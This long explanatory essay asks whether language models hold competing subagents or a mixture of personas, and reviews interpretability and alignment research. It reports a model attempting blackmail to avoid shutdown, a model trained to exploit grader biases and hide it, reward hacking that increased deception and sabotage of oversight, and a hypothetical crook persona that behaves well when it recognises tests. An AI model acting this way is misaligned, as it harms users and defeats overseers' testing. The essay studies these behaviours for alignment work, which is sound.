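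The model's apparent distress doesn't show that there are two agents either. Anthropic found that a feature for panic and anxiety was active during thrashing, and a feature for frustration was active in some cases. But the panic feature was also active in many long stretches of reasoning that expressed no distress, and the frustration feature was active when the model was just stuck on an integral. The model also writes that its "fingers" are possessed, which is how a person would describe a typing mistake. Exasperation is a likely continuation of text in which someone has just written the wrong number several times. The conflict may therefore be between two mechanisms, while a single persona comments on the result.

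When Anthropic interviewed Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the model described thrashing as its own computation being "overridden by something external to its reasoning". This description fits the circuit the researchers traced, but it is weak evidence, because Anthropic interviewed three instances of the model and gave two of them the document setting out Claude's intended values, drafts of the system card, or both.

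### Voices that take turns

Some models' reasoning contains something closer to a debate. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B learn through reinforcement learning to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) proposes that these models reason better by imitating a conversation between several perspectives, which it calls a "society of thought".

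In one set of experiments, base models developed more conversational behaviour even though training rewarded them only for correct answers. In another, models first trained on conversational examples improved at reasoning faster than models first trained on monologues. The conversational behaviour therefore seems to help models reason.

But the voices take turns on the page, with one proposing a method and then another objecting. Hobbes offered this kind of alternation as an alternative to simultaneous conflict. A single author can also write speakers who disagree, as Plato did in the *Republic*.

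To show that the proposer and the critic are active at the same time, a researcher would have to find the critic's objection inside the network while the model is still writing the proposer's lines. The objection might well be there, since a writer of dialogue often has the next objection ready. But the network might only be preparing the critic's next lines. For the two to compete, the critic would also have to influence the proposer's words.

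The training also does little to encourage separate aims in the voices. Each agent in Humphrys's creature learns from its own rewards, whereas the whole network in these experiments receives one reward for a correct answer. If a voice kept pushing its own proposal and this led to wrong answers, training would tend to weaken that habit. The voices may still be thin personas, each with its own outlook, but their disagreement serves the shared goal of answering correctly.

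### Competition for a workspace

In Baars's theory, experts compete to write on a single blackboard, the global workspace. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for something similar in Anthropic's models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in activity at one layer affects activity at the last layer, from which the model's next word can be read. They averaged this effect over a thousand sample texts. This gives each word in the model's vocabulary a direction of internal activity that makes the model more likely to say that word, now or later. The lens thus turns the network's activity into a ranked list of words the model is disposed to say, including words it may never write.

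For example, when the model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appears in the lens, though it appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts with an unspoken intermediate step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. The workspace is also small, with about 25 of these directions meaningfully active at once. They account for at most a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

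Limited space can lead to competition. In one experiment, researchers blended a network's input codes for two countries and placed the blend after phrases such as "My sister has always wanted to visit". In the early layers, the activity reflected the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, the activity was close to that for one country or the other, and it switched abruptly between them when the proportions crossed a threshold. Even the most evenly balanced blends tended to end up close to one country.

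This looks like a contest with one winner, whereas a mixture should keep some weight on both possibilities. But networks don't resolve every uncertainty this way. If they did, Shkolnikov's models would have concentrated probability on one secret number before sampling, and their answers would not have been spread over all ten. The abrupt choice may occur only when a model identifies which word it has read.

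The researchers also had the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words it had read were in the workspace at a time, and older words dropped out. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list was in the workspace after the model had read the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. When a list changed from animals to colours, a single colour displaced most of the animals. Concepts seem to compete for space in the workspace mainly when they are unrelated.

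These concepts, such as "shark", have no aims that staying in the workspace would serve. Gurnee and colleagues report "some degree of competition" for access, but they are unsure whether it resembles the sharp competition that the theory predicts in people. They do not claim to have found separate processors competing for entry, as the theory describes in the brain.

### Preferences behind the text

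The same study found activity that opposes what the model is writing. The researchers found out which of two outcomes the Assistant preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then wrote the beginning of the Assistant's reply so that it chose the other outcome. Immediately after the choice, the word "BUT" appeared strongly in the lens. It was much weaker in the base model, and when the researchers made the Assistant state a falsehood.

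The model rarely objected in its written reply, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for the option the researchers had chosen. When the opening contained a factual error or attributed an obviously wrong preference to someone else, the model argued for that claim only 3% of the time.

The objection and the opposing text are active at the same step, and the objection reflects something the Assistant prefers. But it doesn't require a second persona. An employee who reads out a statement she disagrees with may think "but" without having a second self. The measurement also covers only the moment after the choice, so the objection may have faded before it could affect the argument that followed.

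A similar signal appears when the model plays another character. Gurnee and colleagues had it write as 40 characters, including a demon, a cynic and a poet. At the start of its replies, "disclaimer" and "fictional" often ranked highly in the lens. They did not when the model wrote as Claude, and never did in the base model. The post-trained model seems to represent how far a character departs from the Assistant. This need not mean that rival processes compete, since a novelist can know that her demon is fictional without that knowledge competing with the character.

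An experiment by Marks and colleagues gives better evidence that the Assistant's preferences can influence what other characters say. They used an unfinished user message that offered the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and stopped just before the result. In one version, heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant helping to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

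The preferred task was sometimes on heads and sometimes on tails, and across 50 versions the model tended to choose whichever result led to it. The base model typically gave both results about the same probability, so the preference seems to come from post-training. It affected the text while the user, not the Assistant, was speaking.

Marks and colleagues suggest several explanations. The network itself may have acquired preferences like the Assistant's, or it may have learned to predict stories that go the way the Assistant would like. The Assistant's traits may also have carried over into everything the model writes. A general reluctance to produce text that leads towards harm could have a similar effect. Testing the model on harmless tasks that the Assistant dislikes to different degrees could separate these explanations further. If the model's odds of choosing the better result rose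 with the Assistant's dislike, they would resemble Humphrys's W-values, which depend on what an agent stands to lose.

Another experiment may seem to release a suppressed part of the model. Gurnee and colleagues placed Sonnet 4.5 in a fictional company and gave it access to the company's emails. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that day. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed words such as "threat", "survival" and "leverage", as well as "fake" and "fictional".

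In 180 runs, the model never attempted blackmail. The researchers then took away its recognition that the scenario was fake by removing the directions for words connected with tests and fiction, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Concepts that could support blackmail had already been active alongside that recognition.

But removing "fake" also changes how the situation appears to the model. A single character might refuse to blackmail someone in an obvious test but blackmail them to avoid a real shutdown. As with the thirsty patient's contaminated water, the evidence and the stakes change together. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused, because it judged blackmail wrong.

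Gurnee and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in the systems that grade AI replies, and to hide that it was doing so. It tended, for instance, to add chocolate to recipes. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. They appeared more often when a request touched one of the biases, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and never in a comparison model without the hidden objective.

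In this model, an aim stays active even when the model can do little to pursue it, and becomes more active when the model has an opportunity. This is quite close to how Humphrys's agents behave. However, the researchers put the aim there themselves, and it belongs to the Assistant that the model is writing as. They did not find a second persona opposing it.

### Building an agent from other agents

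A precise account of how subagents combine would make them easier to look for. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, by Su Hyeong Lee, Risi Kondor and Richard Ngo, develops one. It represents an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes. The agent's utility for an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome, so it gets more utility from outcomes it considers more likely.

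A composite agent multiplies its members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, and then rescales the results to add up to one:

P(x) ∝ P₁(x)^w₁ × P₂(x)^w₂ × …

The weights w₁, w₂, … add up to one. Under the theory, a composition must make every member strictly better off. On a natural reading, member i's welfare in the group is its average log score when outcomes come from the pooled distribution, Σ P(x) log Pᵢ(x). Without the group, outcomes would come from Pᵢ, and the member's welfare would be Σ Pᵢ(x) log Pᵢ(x).

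Suppose two agents are choosing a holiday, and both give the seaside a probability of 0.95. One gives the mountains 0.04 and a city 0.01, and the other gives the mountains 0.01 and the city 0.04. Multiplying their probabilities with equal weights, then rescaling, gives the seaside 0.96 and the other two 0.02 each. Each agent's average log score rises from −0.224 to −0.207 (in natural logarithms), so both benefit. Averaging their probabilities instead would lower the score to −0.244. Multiplying helps because it moves probability from the options they disagree about to the one they both favour.

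Strict unanimity is impossible when there are only two outcomes. Each member could gain only if the group favoured its preferred outcome more strongly than it does, but the pooled probability lies between the members' own probabilities, so the member with the strongest preference can't gain. For example, if the only options are 24 and 48, no composition could benefit both sides. We therefore learn more from the theory about when parts can form a coherent whole than about how they compete.

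The theory also allows agents to contain smaller agents. This could make the count of agents meaningless, because copying a member and dividing its weight between the copies leaves the pooled distribution unchanged. An analysis by Lee and colleagues rules out such trivial duplication.

In their framework's version of the Waluigi effect, drawing out a benevolent persona induces an antagonistic counterpart. To a first approximation, making the counterpart appear and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more than only reinforcing the benevolent persona. This mathematical result depends on the framework's definitions, and whether a particular trained model contains such a counterpart is an empirical question.

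Neither the way a language model computes its scores nor its output settles whether it contains competing members. A network's scores for the next word are sums of contributions from its components, and adding scores multiplies odds, which seems to fit the theory. But any division of the network into two halves would give two factors, so this makes it too easy to find members. Different pairs of members could also produce the same output. In the example of kind and unkind words, the pooled odds of 1.5 to 1 could equally have come from two members with odds of 3 to 1 and 3 to 4.

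To find real members, a researcher would have to identify the same parts across many different prompts, predict which text each part makes more likely in new prompts, and check that removing a part removes its predicted contribution. The researcher would also need evidence that a part's probabilities express preferences. The theory assumes this by using the log score as an agent's utility, but a forecaster who gives rain a 90% chance doesn't necessarily want it to rain. Similarly, a part of a language model might make a sad ending likely only because stories of that kind usually end sadly.

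### Raising the stakes for a suppressed persona

Researchers could use the unfinished letter to test for real competition. Suppose a model is completing it as a nurse rather than a con man. For the two to be competing, the network would have to keep computing what the con man would do even while it wrote the nurse's kindly sentences. Activity that only represents the possibility that the writer is a con man wouldn't be enough.

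This activity should also follow the con man's aims. For example, if he wants the reader to call a particular phone number, the activity should increase when the reader seems likely to call. If the reader refuses, it should shift to another way of getting the same result. The aim has to be one the nurse doesn't share, because if it were simply money, a change in the letter might only show that the nurse was tempted too.

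The researchers could then raise the value of the call to the con man without changing the evidence about who is writing. One way is to train a small model on artificial letters in which the value of the call is unrelated to the type of writer.

If the model has only a posterior over authors, it should mention the phone number in its letters equally often however much the call is worth. If the con man is a competing subagent, the model should mention the number more often as the call's value rises, just as the Food subagent bids more when eating brings a larger reward. Removing the con man's activity from the network should then remove this increase.

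Researchers could extend the experiment with the unvoiced "BUT" in a similar way, making the unwanted option progressively worse for the Assistant to see whether the objection eventually changes the written reply. That would test whether the objection's influence grows with the stakes, although both sides would still belong to the Assistant.

A model trained only to predict letters gets no reward when the reader calls the con man's number, so there is no obvious reason for this training to produce a part that tries to get the reader to call. Further training that rewarded the model for each call could produce one. Running the same test before and after that training would show whether the reward had turned the con man from a possible author into a process that competes with others as the model writes.

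## Whether evidence or reward decides which persona appears

Post-training gives a language model both evidence and rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies, which are evidence about what the Assistant is like. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If a chatbot starts flattering its users, it may have learned from examples that the Assistant is a flatterer, or flattery may have scored well.

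If a language model is only unsure who is writing, the weight it gives each persona should depend on the evidence about the author, whereas a subagent's influence in a person should depend on what the subagent stands to gain or lose. Reward complicates this contrast because training can increase the weight of a flattering persona when its responses score well, even if that persona doesn't care about scores.

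### The persona selection model

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues treats every training example as evidence about a character. On their account, a base model has learned a distribution over personas, so the Assistant in a dialogue might be helpful, rude or manipulative. Training on a reply makes the personas likely to have given it more probable and the others less probable. The result is still a distribution, so the text of a conversation can shift it further. For example, if a user fills a prompt with dialogues in which the Assistant complies with harmful requests, they are strong evidence that it will comply with the next one.

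On this account, training should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give the replies it encourages. The account also allows post-training to teach new skills, such as calling a software tool, if the network represents them as skills the Assistant has.

In a stricter version, which Marks and colleagues call the "fine-tuning = conditioning" view, post-training does little more than reweight hypotheses the base model already had. A post-trained model would still be a pure predictor, with a different posterior. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence.

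In 2023, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although its training had included no examples of German replies. Nobody had rewarded it for using German, so the change must have come from the evidence about Pangolin in its training.

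### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that fine-tuning GPT-4o on intentionally insecure code made it give malicious replies to unrelated prompts. They called this emergent misalignment. Their training data contained 6,000 programming requests, each paired with a reply that had a security flaw.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) showed that training on bad advice has the same effect. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, and had GPT-4o write correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. They then fine-tuned each copy of GPT-4o on one kind of answer in one area and tested it with 44 prompts. Copies trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, and copies trained on correct answers did not. When asked for quick ways to make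 money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

Even badly affected models don't always behave maliciously. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. This would make sense if training had made a malicious Assistant persona more likely without removing the others, though some test questions may also just give more opportunity for malicious answers.

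The persona selection model explains these results by treating bad advice as evidence against a competent, ethical Assistant and for a malicious, subversive or sarcastic one. A sceptic could object that careless programmers far outnumber malicious ones, so the theory would have explained a merely careless Assistant equally well. The objection has some force for insecure code. It is harder to apply to another experiment that Marks and colleagues cite, in which a model trained to use archaic names for birds also stated that the United States has 38 states. People who used those names mostly lived in the nineteenth century, so in this case the theory predicts a particular result.

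Wang and colleagues also found that training on subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than training on obviously wrong advice, which was more likely to produce satirical or absurd replies. One would expect this if training examples were evidence about character. Someone who says never to see a doctor may be joking, while plausible bad advice is more likely to come from someone who means harm.

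### Characters inside the network

To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity down into features. They looked for features that became more active after the harmful training and tested whether changing them changed the model's behaviour. They call the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature. In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made misaligned versions behave better.

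The feature also changed before the behaviour did. When only 5% of the training examples contained malicious code or bad health advice, the feature was already substantially more active, but the models still scored zero for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. A guess about the Assistant could therefore become stronger for some time before it affected any of the sampled replies.

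*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four openly available models. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in models that had been well behaved, and adjusting features in misaligned models returned their behavior almost to normal. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Such stories are a plausible origin for the features, but the search doesn't prove that these documents created them.

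In 2025, Chen and colleagues introduced another way to find a character trait. Researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to show the opposite. The difference in the network's average activity between the two sets of replies is a "persona vector", and adding it to the network's activity strengthens the trait. Marks and colleagues emphasise that the same vectors are involved whether a prompt or further training changes the model's character. They take this as a sign that training works like conditioning.

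Their theory implies that such vectors should exist before post-training. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tested this by extracting vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) from OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published copies saved throughout its training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of the base model's training and could still steer the finished assistant. The base model kept refining them, as the later vectors pointed in noticeably different directions. Evil was easy to extract very early, while humour had barely emerged by the end. Post-training reduced the evil and sycophantic traits mainly when it began using people's preferences between replies.

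These experiments support the claim that post-training reuses characters from ordinary text. But they do not show what makes a character stronger, since evidence and reward could both act through the same vector.

In one experiment, Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, with a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. The model received only a score for each answer, with no examples to imitate, and it still became broadly misaligned. In its written reasoning, it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward activated a representation the model already had. If so, reward can bring out a persona much as examples do.

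### The Assistant among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) mapped where the Assistant lies among a model's possible characters in *The Assistant Axis*. They had three openly available models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, using five instructions for each role, and averaged the network's activity for each role. The roles differed mainly in how much they resembled the Assistant. Reviewers and consultants were close to it, while ghosts and bards were at the other extreme. They define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the average activity for the default Assistant and the average for the other roles.

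The axis seems to come largely from pretraining. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models along it towards the Assistant, the models more often completed "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would, and less often mentioned religious or spiritual purposes. The Assistant therefore seems to have begun as a mixture of helpful human professionals and acquired other traits, such as being an AI, during post-training.

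Conversations can also move a model along the axis. In simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, requests for help with coding or writing kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. The user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved from the previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's earlier position.

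This counts slightly against the view that a model is estimating one fixed author. On that view, earlier turns should carry a lot of weight, as in the two-author example, where a long run of kind words made the kind author's lead very hard to reverse. But the same person may sound quite different when comforting a friend and when correcting a spreadsheet. The axis measures how much a reply resembles the Assistant's usual replies, and this can change while the probable author stays the same.

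Distance from the Assistant doesn't determine whether a character is dangerous. When Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B adopt a role and then asked it a harmful question, it tended to comply more often if the role was further from the Assistant. But the demon gave more harmful answers than the angel, even though the two roles were about equally far away. The text still has to indicate which unfamiliar character is speaking.

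### Changing what an example implies

If examples work as evidence, their effect should depend on what else could explain them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) tested a method based on this idea. Before fine-tuning a model on harmful examples, they added an instruction that asked for the harmful trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant." They then tested the model without the instruction. Adding the instruction during training almost eliminated emergent misalignment across three kinds of training data, but the models still learned the narrow habit in the data, such as writing insecure code.

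Suppose a malicious Assistant is ten times as likely as a helpful one to write insecure code for a user who didn't ask for it. By Bayes' rule, each example of such code multiplies the odds that the Assistant is malicious by ten. If the prompt asks for insecure code, a helpful Assistant that follows instructions might be just as likely as a malicious one to write it, so the same code would leave the odds unchanged.

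The wording of the instruction matters. An instruction stating that the model's code often contained subtle errors worked, but a very similar one that didn't mention errors did not. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on harmless data in which the Assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. Even this caused some misalignment, which the instruction to be evil reduced.

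These results are hard to explain solely by what training favours, because training pushes the model towards the same replies with or without the instruction. But the model need not be reasoning about anyone's motives. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction makes the examples less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. In a simple test that involved no malicious character, they trained a model on answers to maths problems that were in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. When the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" accompanied the training, the model later answered in English, often still in capitals.

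Wichers and colleagues, in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the more strongly an instruction brings out a trait before training, the more it prevents the model from learning that trait. If the instruction brought out the trait too strongly, training could reduce it. This fits both explanations. Someone who expects an extremely brief reply and gets a moderately brief one should conclude that the writer is less terse than expected, and a network trained on that reply would also have to become less terse.

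The malicious persona remains in an inoculated model. Tan and colleagues found that instructing such a model to write insecure code could still bring out broad misalignment, even though they had never used that instruction in training, and they don't fully understand why.

### How closely training follows Bayes' rule

The starting model seems to matter, as a prior should. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Marks and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Tice and colleagues, in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AI systems to a base model's training text made the assistant behave worse after post-training.

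But a model's behavior after training doesn't reflect an exact count of the evidence. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 secure examples, its misalignment had almost disappeared. If each insecure example doubled the odds of a malicious Assistant and each secure example halved them, 120 secure examples would cancel only 120 of the 6,000 insecure ones.

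Correct health advice worked almost as well as secure code, but left the model more likely to write insecure code. This suggests that training on health advice mostly suppressed the malicious character and left more of the narrow habit of writing insecure code. A defender of the conditioning view could reply that training gives recent examples extra weight, or that the network infers that the Assistant has changed. Both replies are reasonable, but if either is right, Bayes' rule alone can't predict how many examples it takes to change a model's character.

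### How reward can act like evidence

Reward can change a persona's weight in almost exactly the way evidence does. When developers use reinforcement learning, they often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The number β sets the size of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result is

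P_new(text) = P_start(text) × exp(reward(text) ÷ β) ÷ Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the same form as Bayes' rule. The starting model supplies the prior, and exp(reward ÷ β) takes the place of the probability that a given author would write the text.

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a proof of the result. If P_new is the ideal distribution above, then training maximises β log Z − β × KL(new model, P_new). Z doesn't depend on the new model, and the KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best possible model is P_new.

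Suppose the starting model writes as a flatterer with a weight of 0.1 and as a frank adviser with a weight of 0.9. The flatterer's replies always earn a reward of 1, the adviser's always earn 0, and β is 0.5. Training multiplies the flatterer's weight by exp(1 ÷ 0.5), or about 7.39, and leaves the adviser's unchanged. The weights are then 0.739 and 0.9. Rescaling them to sum to 1 gives the flatterer a weight of 0.739 ÷ 1.639, or about 0.45.

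A weight of 0.45 for the flatterer is a compromise between reward and penalty. It gives a total of 0.25 for the quantity being maximised, compared with 0.1 if the weight stayed at 0.1. If the weight rose to 1, the penalty would outweigh the reward and the total would be −0.15.

A Bayesian would also raise the flatterer's weight to 0.45 after reading a text that a flatterer was 7.39 times as likely to write. But here the weight rose because the grader rewarded flattery, without any evidence that the flatterer was more likely to be the author.

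Doubling the reward raises the flatterer's weight further, to 0.86, whereas doubling the money that the con man hoped to steal didn't make him any more likely to be the author of the unfinished letter. Reinforcement learning resembles competition between subagents in that how much is at stake affects the outcome. But Humphrys's Food agent bids more because of its own expected loss, while the flatterer doesn't bid at all. Training raises the flatterer's weight much as a farmer changes the next generation by breeding from his best sheepdogs, whether or not the dogs want to be chosen.

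The timing also differs. Subagents compete while the creature acts, whereas reward changes a model's parameters during training. When the finished model writes to a user, nobody is scoring its replies, and only the text can change how much weight each persona gets. A model could therefore behave as a mixture of personas, with a prior that reflects past rewards. Telling it that its flattery now earns twice the reward shouldn't give the flattering persona more weight, unless the remark is evidence about who is speaking or the persona has come to care about reward.

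Real training only approximates the ideal that the formula describes. Without the penalty, the ideal model would produce only the text with the highest reward. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), training with the penalty often gives much the same result as training without it and stopping at the same distance from the starting model. Korbak and colleagues also admit that their account doesn't explain some regularities in real training, such as how the average reward grows as a model moves away from its starting point.

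The formula also doesn't cover prompts that weren't part of the training. A model rewarded for bad medical advice could in principle learn to give bad advice only about medicine and remain honest about everything else. For emergent misalignment to occur, the network must carry some shared idea of the Assistant from one kind of prompt to another. The persona selection model adds this shared idea.

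A persona's starting weight seems to matter in practice. When Wang and colleagues trained models with reward, those without safety training became more misaligned than those with it. They found no such difference when the models learned by imitation. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce a bad answer before a grader can reward it, so a persona that almost never appears has few chances to gain weight.

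### Where prediction is not enough

In the coin-toss experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually continued the user's message with the result that led to the Assistant's preferred task, while its base model typically showed no such preference. If post-training only changed a model's estimate of the Assistant's character, it shouldn't change the model's prediction of how a user's coin lands.

The Assistant's preferences aren't evidence about how a fair coin will land, so the conditioning view can explain the result only if the model has come to give more weight to an author who arranges events to suit the Assistant, as a novelist can give her hero good luck. The model's prediction about the coin then looks more like choosing an outcome than estimating a probability.

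Post-training can also override an obvious continuation. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, outside any dialogue, and the model always changed the subject immediately. A pure predictor would usually continue the list, as most writers of such a document would.

Post-trained models also contain some features that their base models lack. Marks and colleagues cite one study in which these made up less than 1% of the features. Many of them relate to behaviour typical of assistants, such as refusing requests or answering questions about the model's emotions. They could still be important despite being so few, since a single feature for refusal could affect many replies. But a new feature could just be part of how the network represents the Assistant, so its existence doesn't show that anything besides the Assistant has aims.

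Other behaviour still looks much like simple prediction. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a code file instead of writing a poem. If an agent with its own goals were always at work behind the Assistant, one might expect more signs of it in cases like this.

### From the operating system to the shoggoth

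Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what, besides the Assistant, might have aims, with their image of the operating system at one end and their image of the alien creature at the other. A looser version of the operating-system view allows small additions during post-training, such as a filter that blocks sexual content. The filter changes what the user sees, but it doesn't plan or pursue anything.

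The alien creature, known as a shoggoth, could distort its performance of the Assistant whenever this suited it, or even drop the role. Knowing the Assistant's character would then not be enough to predict what the system will do.

The router view lies between these extremes. A router is a mechanism, learned in post-training, that selects which persona the model enacts. Suppose developers train a chatbot to keep its users talking. The network might develop personas with different interests and switch to another one whenever it estimates that the user is probably getting bored. The system would then work to hold the user's attention even if none of its personas wanted to. Similarly, Humphrys's creature brought food home although neither Food nor Hide had planned it.

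A router could mislead people without any persona lying. In another example from Marks and colleagues, a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers then train it to answer questions well but deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to write as a dishonest Alice who pretends not to know, or it might write as Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, the user still gets a false idea of what the system knows, but a tool that looks for signs of a lying character might find none because Bob really doesn't know.

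With a router, the training objective can affect the choice of persona while the model is writing. The chatbot drops a persona because the user seems bored, and boredom is not evidence of a different author. A router therefore departs more clearly from the single-author picture than a prior changed by past rewards does. It doesn't involve competition between personas either, because the router alone chooses among them. Marks and colleagues present both examples as hypothetical. They expect a router to be simple compared with the personas and to have a goal that is predictable from the training, and they think it might fail in unfamiliar situations.

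In other views, another persona might be playing the Assistant, either faithfully or with changes that serve its own ends, like an actor who has Hamlet call for higher pay for actors. Or the network might be telling a story in which a helpful Assistant later becomes corrupt. The Assistant would then turn bad because of the plot, without having planned to.

Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect personas to explain most of an assistant's behaviour. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already had, and reusing a persona is an easy way for a network to fit the training. They compare this reuse to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for many purposes. But networks that started with no knowledge of people have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning, so agency doesn't have to come from personas. Marks and colleagues are unsure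 how the role of personas will change as post-training grows. It grew substantially during 2025, and they didn't find personas a worse guide to assistants' behaviour over that time.

### Selecting a persona or distorting it

Critics of the persona selection model can accept that the Assistant begins as a persona but argue that reinforcement learning gradually distorts it rather than selecting another. For instance, an honest Assistant that is often rewarded for convenient half-truths might stop counting them as dishonest. It could eventually become unlike any character in the base model's training text. The comparison with forelimbs is consistent with this, since a whale's flipper has the same ancestry as a human arm but does a very different job.

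The formula for reward allows both selection and distortion. Suppose the model has only one persona, an adviser who flatters in 10% of replies. If flattery earns a reward of 1, other replies earn 0 and β is 0.5, the adviser will flatter in 45% of replies after training. These are the same numbers as when training selected a separate flatterer, so we can't tell from the amount of flattery which of the two happened.

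We might be able to tell from the adviser's other habits whether training has selected a flatterer or only distorted the adviser. If it has selected a flatterer, the model should also take on other traits that tend to go with flattery in people, even where no reward encouraged them. Otherwise, those traits should mostly stay as they were.

Wang and colleagues found that rewarding o3-mini for bad advice made it misbehave on unrelated questions, which suggests that the training selected a different persona. Training a model to cheat on real programming tasks did not make it broadly misaligned on their main test, but it did increase deception and sabotage of oversight. The toxic persona feature also became more active in that model, so the training may have both distorted the Assistant and given more weight to a worse character.

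## What each view implies for alignment

Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend. A chatbot may behave badly because it has given a bad character too much weight or because it contains a part that works against the rest. The difference matters for alignment because the two faults appear in different places and need different repairs.

### One bad conversation in a hundred

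Suppose a bank's chatbot answers questions about savings, and the model behind it gives a weight of 0.99 to an honest adviser and 0.01 to a crook. The adviser recommends a worthless fund by mistake in one reply out of a thousand, and the crook recommends it in half of his replies. If each conversation has twenty replies, a hundred conversations will contain about twelve bad recommendations on average, and about ten of them will come from the one conversation the crook writes.

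If the crook is instead a subagent with a 1% share of influence, and the model pools the adviser and the crook, the chance of a bad recommendation rises only from 0.1% to about 0.107% per reply. The crook matters more where the adviser is undecided. If the adviser is equally willing to recommend either of two funds and the crook favours one by 999 to 1, the model will recommend that fund 51.7% of the time. Over a million such replies, that fund would get about 17,000 extra recommendations, but nobody could identify a particular conversation in which the chatbot went wrong.

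In the mixture, the first bad recommendation is a strong warning because it raises the crook's weight from 0.01 to 0.83 and the chance that the next reply is bad to 42%. The bank could limit the damage by starting a new conversation, which returns the crook's weight to 0.01. Under pooling, one bad recommendation doesn't make the next more likely, so starting a new conversation wouldn't help. The bank would have to count recommendations across many conversations, and would need about 6,600 replies for an 80% chance of detecting the shift from 50% to 51.7%.

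A subagent's influence can also vary by situation. In Humphrys's creature, an agent takes control only when it would lose more by yielding than its rival has bid, so a weak agent wins only in the situations that matter most to it. A crook of this kind might leave small savers alone and take over only when a customer mentioned an inheritance, so repeating an ordinary question would never reveal him.

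### What a failure rate can tell

If each test conversation has a 1% chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one of 300 does is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. This assumes the conversations are independent. Three hundred replies in a single conversation would not be independent, because most would come from the same author.

The calculation also assumes that the crook misbehaves as often during tests as he does otherwise. If he recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves well in them, the failure rate under test falls to 0.1%, and 300 conversations have only a 26% chance of exposing him. Restoring that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 conversations, and no number would be enough if he recognised every test.

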